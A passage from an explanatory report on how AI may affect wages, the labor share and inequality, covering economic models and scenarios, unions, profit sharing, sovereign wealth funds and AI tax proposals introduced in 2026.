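### Care workers and Baumol's effect

AI can even make some services more expensive without making anyone less productive. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s, using the performing arts as an example. Musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's time, but their pay has risen enormously because otherwise they would have taken other jobs, so concerts have become more expensive compared with factory goods.

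The same can happen with child care. For example, clerks and care workers may earn the same because people can move between the two jobs. If AI then doubles the number of forms a clerk can process, competition for clerks raises pay in both jobs.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in both jobs | $20 | $30 |
| Forms a clerk processes per hour | 10 | 20 |
| Price of a form | $2.00 | $1.50 |
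| Price of an hour of care | $20 | $30 |
| Forms that an hour's pay buys | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of care that an hour's pay buys | 1 | 1 |

The care worker is no faster than before, but she gets a 50 percent raise, and an hour of her pay buys twice as many forms. Her customers pay 50 percent more for care, but if their pay has risen as much as hers, they can afford just as much care as before and have more left for everything else. The dollar amounts matter less than they seem to. If hourly pay had stayed at $20, a form would cost $1, an hour of care would still cost $20, and everyone could buy the same things as they can with the raise.

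People whose income doesn't keep up are worse off. A retired man on a fixed pension can afford a third less home care when its price rises from $20 to $30. He pays less for forms, but he probably doesn't buy many. Governments that pay for care also face rising costs. If they refuse to pay more, there may be a shortage of care workers instead of higher prices.

Employment has been moving toward this kind of work. Coyle and colleagues report that eight categories of services that people could also do at home, including child care, home health care and food service, grew from about 11 percent of US jobs in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025. Baumol's effect may be part of the reason, since work that machines can't speed up needs more people as demand grows. An aging population and more women in paid jobs would also have increased these services' share of employment.

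AI could raise productivity in care a little. If a home care worker spends a tenth of her day writing notes and AI halves that, she has about 6 percent more time for patients. But parents don't want one person looking after twice as many toddlers, and regulators often don't allow it.

The raise in the table depends on clerks remaining in demand. If AI doubles what each clerk can do and customers don't want many more forms, offices will employ fewer clerks. Some of them will look for care work, which would push down care workers' pay, as in the version of Jackson and Kanik's model where displaced workers crowd into other jobs. Care would get cheaper compared with other things, and the retired man would gain because the care worker earned less.

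## Would workers still gain if AI could do much more of the work?

AI currently saves only about 2 percent of US work hours, so pay records can't show what would happen to workers if it did a third of all work, or nearly all of it. Economists who model those cases get results ranging from steadily rising wages to a collapse in wages, mostly because they make different assumptions about what would still be scarce.

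### Three scenarios for 2030

In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues calculate what three rates of AI progress would mean for the US economy at the start of 2030. They divide workers into two groups. "Cognitive" workers have management, professional, sales or office jobs, and AI can do some of their tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers, does work that AI doesn't affect directly. Percentages with a plus or minus sign compare each scenario with an economy without AI.

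| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output (GDP) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, cognitive workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Average wage, other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
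| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

None of the scenarios is a forecast. All three start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026 and barely differ until after 2027, so current data can't rule any of them out. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, the typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. Those answers show what people expect rather than what is likely, and fewer than a third of respondents answered every question required for the model.

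Workers as a group gain little in any of the scenarios, and owners gain much more. In the extreme scenario, income also shifts between workers, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. Suppose the clerk and an electrician each earn $1,200 a week in mid-2026. Without AI, both would earn about $1,270 in 2030, after inflation. In the extreme scenario, the electrician earns about $1,700 and the clerk earns about $1,125 if she still has a job.

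Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly their wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, those with jobs would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. The average wage of all workers also depends on the elasticity of the supply of capital. It would be 10 percent higher than without AI if the elasticity were 3, but about 9 percent lower if it were 1.

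Robotics is the model's most important omission. Electricians do well in the extreme scenario because AI makes office work abundant while physical work stays scarce. If robots could wire houses, electricians would lose that advantage and displaced clerks would have fewer jobs to move to. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

Other simplifications also make the results look better for workers. In the model, a clerk who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once, and layoffs never cause a slump by reducing spending. But the model also leaves out productivity gains in tasks that machines already did before 2024, which could raise growth and help sustain the labor share.

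### How far can the labor share fall?

Workers as a group can earn as much as before from a smaller share of a bigger economy. The economist Alex Tabarrok works out how much smaller in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (September 2026):

> break-even labor share = 60% × output without AI / output with AI

If output per person grows by 2 percent a year, it is 22 percent higher after ten years. If AI raises growth to 5 percent a year, output per person is 63 percent higher. The break-even share is then 60 × 1.22 / 1.63, or about 45 percent. With growth of 10 percent a year, the break-even share is about 28 percent.

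Tabarrok applies this to three stylized views of AI. The last column follows from his figures.

| View | Growth per year | Labor share after ten years | Break-even share | Labor income compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59% | −5% |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% | +5% |
| Technology optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 28% | −19% |

As Tabarrok stresses, a transfer of only 5.3 percent of GDP would make up workers' loss in the bottom row. But the percentage is small because the economy has more than doubled. Without the transfer, workers as a group would earn almost a fifth less than if there were no AI.

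How quickly the labor share falls also matters. If it fell to 45 percent within four years while output grew by 5 percent a year, labor income at that point would be about 16 percent lower than without AI. A falling labor share also doesn't guarantee fast growth. In an example from Korinek and colleagues with scarce capital and no new tasks for people, output is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labor income is about 7 percent lower.

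The extreme scenario is close to Tabarrok's break-even point:

> 1.32 × 45 / 60 = 0.99

In the model, total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs, which cancels out most of the gain. Cognitive workers together earn 31 percent less, and other workers together gain about the same dollar amount. Almost all of the additional output goes to owners of capital.

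### What would make wages collapse?

Even in the extreme scenario, people still do about half of today's cognitive work and all physical work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens as machines approach the ability to do everything. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a person can.)

In their model, output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Tasks that only people can do are therefore bottlenecks, and people who do them earn good money. As automation advances, machines spread out over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer. If a machine can do as much of an automated task as a worker can, labor stays scarce only while:

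> machines per worker > share of tasks machines can do / share only people can do

With ten machines per worker, labor stops being scarce when machines can do about 91 percent of tasks (10/11). Beyond that point, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need, so some have to do work that machines also do, and an hour of work earns no more than an hour of machine time.

Wages can start falling well before machines can do every task. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do just over 80 percent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 percent, even though almost a tenth of tasks still require people. Decades of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

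More investment delays the collapse in wages. With 20 machines per worker, labor stays scarce until machines can do about 95 percent of tasks. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, investment can keep up with automation and wages can rise forever. But if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

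Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 5 years and after 20, the ends of a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year case, wages grow at first but collapse before full automation, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover as investment catches up, like a harsher version of Engels' pause.

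In this model, wages fall to what people could produce without any machines. That is more than zero, but it would still be a disaster for workers whose pay depends on working with machines.

### Could scarce computing power protect wages?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but not about the labor share. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, considers an economy in which computers could do any kind of work if they had enough computing power. Computing power is limited, so a worker is still useful because she saves some of it. If AI competes directly for her work, her pay tends toward the cost of AI that does the same work, as in Jackson and Kanik's model:

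> wage = computing power needed to do her work × what a unit of computing power could produce elsewhere

Suppose replacing the clerk for an hour takes computing power that could produce $40 of output elsewhere. An employer would pay her up to $40. If better software halves the computing power needed, her wage can't stay above $20. Restrepo assumes such improvements eventually stop. The cost of a given AI capability has recently been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, so the level at which it stops falling could matter more to the clerk than how productive the economy becomes.

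Some jobs could still be done only by people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, and only people may do them. But these workers' pay can't keep rising with output, because above a certain wage it would be cheaper to use AI.

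Labor's share of income still falls toward zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. If all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing power, for example, it makes up a smaller share of the total as more computing power is added.

| Units of computing power | Total output, in the same units | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
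| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Workers earn the same amount in every row. All of the growth goes to whoever owns the computing power.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. As in the long-run case described earlier, workers could always go back to the old methods, in this case by working in a zone without AI. In a competitive economy, their total wages outside that zone must therefore be at least as high as they would be inside it.

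This argument assumes that workers need nothing scarce except their own skills. Restrepo acknowledges that it can fail if workers also need resources such as land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources. Ordinary machines and buildings create the same problem in Korinek and Suh's model, because the old methods of production become more expensive once AI can use that capital too. Restrepo's guarantee is therefore weaker for people whose current pay depends on expensive equipment.

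Once AI can do every task that only one group of workers could do before, those workers lose the extra pay that came from being scarce, even if total wages rise. If a shortage of computing power holds back automation, the change is gradual and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful but software limits automation, each software breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's pay.

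### Who would own the capital?

If most income goes to capital, people's incomes will depend mainly on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that this would make inequality extreme. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's theory that wealth becomes more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, additional capital stays valuable without more workers, and the rich can keep getting richer without pushing wages up.

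The clerk earns $62,400 a year. If she has $12,600 in shares, as in the earlier example, a return of 10 percent would give her $1,260 a year. She would need $624,000 in shares to replace her pay at that return.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

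They expect income to become even more unequal than wealth is now. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and AI won't make an ordinary house much more productive. Many of the companies that could gain most are private, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Small differences in returns add up over time, so $1,000 invested at 7 percent for 50 years grows to about 2.6 times as much as $1,000 invested at 5 percent.

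Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share could rise a lot but doubts that labor's share would fall to zero. That would require machines to replace workers perfectly or capital to grow without limit. Capital keeps growing only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and make saving worthwhile. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year because newer models make it obsolete, and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn more than 33 percent a year, however many there already are. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level, and capital's share might then stop at 70 or 80 percent.

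This is a good objection to the claim that labor's share must reach zero, but workers could still lose income even if it is right. If capital's share stopped at 80 percent, output would have to be three times as high as without AI for total labor income to keep up. Capital might also clear the 33 percent hurdle, because robots that can build more robots could earn very high returns. The disagreement is about whether something other than labor would eventually limit the growth of capital.

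The answer also affects what governments should do. Trammell and Patel call for high, progressive taxes on capital worldwide. Albrecht replies that as long as workers still need capital to be productive, such taxes would reduce investment and lower their wages.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Workers could keep a large share of income if customers wanted people to do certain jobs even when machines could do them just as well. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as people get richer, they care more about relationships, status and exclusivity, which will create demand for human work. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people.

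Trammell examines this idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough. In one example, a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

> satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people get less and less from each additional unit. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to people, and the supply of human services stays at one unit per person, spending shifts toward human work as machine-made goods become more plentiful:

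| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 9 | 97% |

Trammell doubts that this will happen, because companies keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today as competitors introduced new drinks. Human services such as concerts also take up time that people could spend on increasingly good alternatives, including things machines might do better.

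The soda comparison isn't very convincing, because most people care more about who looks after their children than about who makes their drinks. Trammell cites better evidence from a 2023 study by Hubmer. It found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, yet labor's share of income fell as the country grew richer because new technology made capital more useful.

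In the simplest models, wages rise even when machines can do everything people can, although labor's share of income falls. Forethought also raises the possibility that labor's share stays high, but only because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums. A clerk who processes invoices would gain little from that, since few customers care whether a person or a machine processes their invoices.

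## Which institutions make firms and owners share the gains?

Employers have so far passed on little of the gains from AI as pay, and shareholders spend little of what they receive. Other institutions can make them share more. Unions can bargain for raises, rival employers can offer higher pay, and governments can tax profits or own shares. Each is another intermediary between the AI model and the worker, with its own drawbacks.

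### Do unions get workers a bigger share?

*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, Economic Policy Institute, 2024) argues that wages have grown slowly for most Americans since 1979 because of employers' power. Economists who assume that employers must compete hard for every worker tend to blame technology, because under that assumption only supply and demand can change pay. If employers can set wages, pay also depends on unions, the minimum wage and how easily people can find other jobs. Bivens and Zipperer point to the late 1990s, when most workers' pay rose because unemployment was low, even as the internet spread and productivity growth sped up.

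In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) credits unions with spreading the gains of the postwar decades. About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6 percent today. Baker blames labor law for the decline, since Canada has a similar economy and its unions have shrunk far less. To rebuild American unions, Baker would let an arbitrator settle the first contract when an employer stalls.

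Both arguments rely on periods when many things changed at once, and research on individual workers and firms supports them only in part. Henry Farber and three co-authors reported in 2021 that US union members had earned roughly 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-members since the 1930s. But John DiNardo and David Lee compared workplaces where unions narrowly won recognition votes in the 1980s and 1990s with those where they narrowly lost, and found almost no difference in wages, though a union that barely wins may be too weak to bargain well. A 2020 Norwegian study by Erling Barth, Alex Bryson and Harald Dale-Olsen used changes in the tax deduction for union dues and found that higher membership raised firms' productivity and wages.

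Danish unions could have won workers a share of AI's gains even though chatbot users there got no detectable raise compared with non-users. About two thirds of employees in Denmark belong to unions, which usually negotiate the same raise for everyone in a job. If unions had used AI's gains to win an extra 1 percent for all office clerks, a comparison of users with non-users would have missed it.

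AI could also weaken unions. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an office that can use AI to process invoices needs its clerks less. Bivens and Zipperer admit that AI might prove different from earlier technologies, but they see no evidence of this yet.

### A contract on AI

Hollywood writers won one of the best-known agreements on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the Writers Guild of America's contract with the studios, AI output does not count as literary material or source material. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could have a model produce a draft and pay a writer $40,000 to fix it. The rule requires the studio to pay her $100,000 for that work. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated, and they cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use it if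 the studio agrees.

Unions can protect pay rates more easily than the amount of work. A writer who works faster with AI keeps the time she saves, because the studio pays by the script, but the contract doesn't guarantee anyone a script. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, mostly because studios made fewer series.

### Does higher pay speed up automation?

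Employers object that higher wages make workers easier to replace, as the earlier invoice example shows. A clerk who costs $1.50 an invoice keeps the work if software costs $1.60. If her union wins a 10 percent raise, she costs $1.65 and her employer switches to the software. This is also "so-so" automation, since the employer saves only 5 cents an invoice compared with paying the higher wage. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found in 2018 that minimum wage increases in the US reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers.

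For frontier AI, the raise may matter less than this suggests, because the price of the software is falling fast. If the price falls 13-fold per year, it drops from $1.65 to $1.50 in about two weeks, so the raise would bring the switch forward by only that long. If it falls 3-fold per year, the raise would bring the switch forward by about a month. The cost of checking the software's work falls more slowly, though, so a raise could make a difference for longer.

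Very large increases in the minimum wage are riskier. Baker calculates that if the federal minimum wage had kept pace with productivity since 1968, it would now be close to $28 an hour, which is above the median wage. Most research on minimum wages covers much lower levels, so it can't show how many employers would automate or close at $28.

Workers could also take more of the gain as time off. Baker suggests a standard week of 36 or 32 hours if AI causes a productivity boom. OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 include a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026), and The Decoder describes pilot programs without loss of pay. The clerk would have to get 25 percent more done per hour to produce as much in 32 hours as in 40. American workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2 percent of their work hours, which would shorten a 40-hour week by only 53 minutes.

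### The freedom to leave

Workers without a union can still get a raise if another employer wants to hire them. Exposure to AI was associated with larger wage gains in states where people change jobs often. But studies of non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join or start a competing business, give clearer evidence that the freedom to leave raises pay.

Oregon banned most non-competes for hourly workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr found that hourly workers' pay then rose 2 to 3 percent relative to pay elsewhere. For the clerk, that would be 60 to 90 cents an hour, about as much as she would get if her employer passed on her entire gain from AI. The ban hurts employers who train people and then lose them to competitors, and those employers may respond by training fewer people.

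The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in 2024. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. California and a few other states have their own bans.

Occupational licenses also restrict movement, but removing them doesn't help everyone. About 24 percent of US workers hold a license or certification, according to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which cites research by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas. They compared states that license the same occupations to different degrees and found that licensing raises pay but reduces employment. If a state makes it easier to become a dental assistant, a displaced clerk's gain may come partly from lower pay for existing dental assistants. Anthropic wants the federal government to pay states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten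 the path to qualification.

The company also proposes wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. Suppose the clerk loses her job at $30 an hour and finds one at $22. A program that covers half the difference would pay her $4 an hour, or $160 a week, for a limited time. US evidence suggests that such programs get people back to work quickly enough to pay for themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

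### A legal claim on profits

A government can also require firms to share profits with their employees. France has done this since 1967, with a standard formula:

> employees' pool = ½ × (profit after tax − 5% of equity) × (wages / value added)

Suppose a firm with 60 employees has $8 million in equity, which is the owners' capital in the firm, and earns $1 million after tax. Its profit above 5 percent of equity is $600,000, and half of that is $300,000. If wages make up 60 percent of value added, which is the firm's output minus the materials and services it buys, employees get 60 percent of the $300,000. That is $180,000, or $3,000 each on average.

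In 1990, France lowered the size at which firms had to share profits with workers from 100 employees to 50. Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar compared the newly covered firms with others and found that profit-sharing raised labor's share of the firms' income by 1.8 percentage points. They found no effect on investment or productivity. Less skilled workers gained, while highly skilled workers' total pay didn't change. One drawback of the rule was that some firms had stayed just below 100 employees before the reform, presumably to avoid sharing profits.

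This is unusually direct evidence that a law can move profits to ordinary workers. But automation would shrink the French pool, because the formula multiplies profits by labor's share of value added. If that share fell from 60 to 45 percent, the same profit would give employees only $135,000. Workers the firm had already replaced would get nothing, and an AI developer with large profits may have few employees to share them with.

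Giving employees shares has similar limits. The clerk would gain only if her employer did well, and if it failed she could lose both her job and her savings.

### Public funds

A public fund can share gains with people regardless of where they work. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the state's oil and gas income abroad and is worth about $2 trillion. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year, which comes to more than $10,000 per resident. Norwegians get this money as public services and lower taxes instead of checks.

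Alaska's oil fund paid each resident a dividend of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress. The 2025 dividend would add 1.6 percent to the clerk's yearly pay. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the fund's assets at over $89 billion. A 5 percent annual withdrawal would come to about $6,000 per resident, but legislators use much of the fund's income for state services. The amount of cash residents get from even a large fund therefore depends on how much politicians allow.

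Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to make people quit their jobs. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people work less while dividend spending creates jobs for others. A dividend large enough to live on could have a different effect.

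Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI fund bill in June 2026. It would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI issue enough new shares to give the government half of their equity. Those receipts include money from data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as models. Sanders' office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, on direct payments and public services. If Congress paid out the full $350 billion in cash, each American would get about $1,000, roughly as much as Alaskans got from their state's fund in 2025.

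That money might be hard to raise. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the companies would have to pay dividends of about 5 percent of their value. Many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, and Anthropic made an operating loss last quarter.

The bill could also discourage new investment, though it wouldn't undo data centers that companies have already built. The tax takes half of the shares companies issue later as well as half of their existing shares. If a company sold new shares to build a data center, private investors would put up all the money and get half of what the data center earned. Companies could borrow instead, but that would add to their debt.

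The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies may also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the government in boardrooms would create perverse incentives. Under the bill, the fund's directors would pursue worker welfare and public safety even when this hurt a company's finances. That might protect workers but could also reduce the value of the fund that pays them.

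### Who would pay a tax on AI?

Taxes on ordinary profits and wages already give the state part of AI's gains. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The increase would be smaller if income shifted from wages to capital, which Iselin and Nunn say the government taxes more lightly.

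Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* disputes this, arguing that both kinds of income face top federal rates of about 40 percent. But Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax rate was 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor and only about 5 percent on equipment and software. Even when top rates are similar, the tax on a new machine can be much lower because companies can deduct its cost.

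Suppose a company pays a 21 percent profit tax and buys a server for $100,000. If it can deduct the whole cost at once, it saves $21,000 in tax, so the server in effect costs $79,000. The company then keeps 79 percent of what the server earns, so its percentage return is the same as without the tax. Investments that barely pay off still go ahead, and the tax falls mostly on rents, the part of profit above what investors need to make the investment. If the company had to spread the deduction over several years, the deduction would be worth less, and the company might not buy the server.

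Senator Ron Wyden's draft plan of August 2026 would end the immediate deduction for data centers and tax their operators' receipts. In Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Tax Foundation economists warn that this could drive data centers overseas, and they would rather tax the resulting profits.

Albrecht's warning that capital taxes lower wages, repeated in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, is strongest when investors can easily put their money elsewhere. They then build fewer data centers until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax. In an economy with a labor share of 60 percent, if a tax raises the rental cost of capital by 3 percent, the average wage falls by 2 percent:

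> 0.4 × 3% / 0.6 = 2%

If the amount of capital were fixed, owners would bear all of a capital tax. So the tax takes most from owners when capital is scarce, which is also when AI does least for wages in Korinek and colleagues' model. When capital is plentiful, the tax does more damage, but workers also gain more from AI without the tax.

Real cases seem to lie in between. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch found in 2018 that German workers bore about half of local business taxes through lower wages. Firms can escape a town's taxes more easily than a country's, so workers might bear less of a national tax. Albrecht's argument about wages leaves out the tax revenue, which the government can give to workers.

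Taxes on AI use can also tax the same spending more than once. In the earlier example, the clerk's employer pays $6 a week for an AI tool, but the companies behind it report a combined $15 in revenue because each pays the next. A 3 percent tax on every sale would take 45 cents, or 7.5 percent of what the employer pays. A company that makes its own chips and runs its own models would owe less, so the tax could help the largest firms. Cato Institute (2026) makes a similar objection to taxes on AI inputs.

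*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that governments should tax final AI services differently from productive investment. A person might pay tax on a chatbot subscription for her own use, while an accounting firm would pay none on the AI that prepares its clients' returns. This avoids taxing the same work repeatedly, but consumers would lose some of the benefit of cheap AI. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, which a company couldn't avoid just by moving its data center abroad.

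So far, much of the owners' gain has come from higher share prices, which the US generally taxes only when the owner sells. If the owner dies first, the heirs never owe income tax on the increase up to that point. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) recommends taxing some of this wealth as it grows or when heirs receive it. That would tax AI fortunes without making AI more expensive to use, but the government would have to value private companies, and owners might have to sell shares to pay the tax.

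### What is in force?

The main federal proposals to tax or share AI's gains are still bills or drafts.

| Proposal in 2026 | Source of the money | What workers would get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Half of large AI companies' shares | Cash or public services | Introduced in June |
| Casar's jobs program | AI companies' token sales or revenue | Publicly funded jobs | Introduced in August |
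| Wyden's data center plan | Fewer tax breaks, tax on receipts | Aid to displaced workers, details open | Draft |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Higher unemployment benefits, training | Introduced in September |

Representative Greg Casar's bill, which has been referred to two U.S. House committees, would tax AI companies to fund jobs. The tax would start at 2 percent of the value of the tokens a company sells (tokens are the small units of text or other data that models process) or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rate would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. At Anthropic's current revenue of about $68 billion a year, 3 percent would raise about $2 billion, enough to pay some 33,000 people as much as the clerk earns. Other companies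 would pay the tax too, but the program would start small.

At 3 percent, the tax would save few jobs, though Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents saving jobs as one of its purposes. Software that enters an invoice for $1.20 would cost about $1.24 with the tax, still well below the $1.50 for a clerk. Companies that run open-weight models would owe the tax only if they used them to cut workforce costs, which would be hard to establish when a firm hires fewer beginners.

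Senator Mark Kelly's bill would guarantee unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of former pay for 26 weeks, with $30 billion in initial funding, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The clerk would get $900 a week, or $23,400 over the 26 weeks. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September. All three bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

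AI companies support sharing the gains in general but have committed to less than is sometimes claimed. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic listed the idea among possible responses to severe disruption, but wrote in its framework that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Anthropic also lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue as options, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

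Britain has launched a £500 million public fund that invests in AI startups, worth about £7 per resident. The closest US equivalent in force is a program of children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to working adults and fund them partly with shares in AI companies, but it concedes that they grow too slowly to make up for job losses in the near term.
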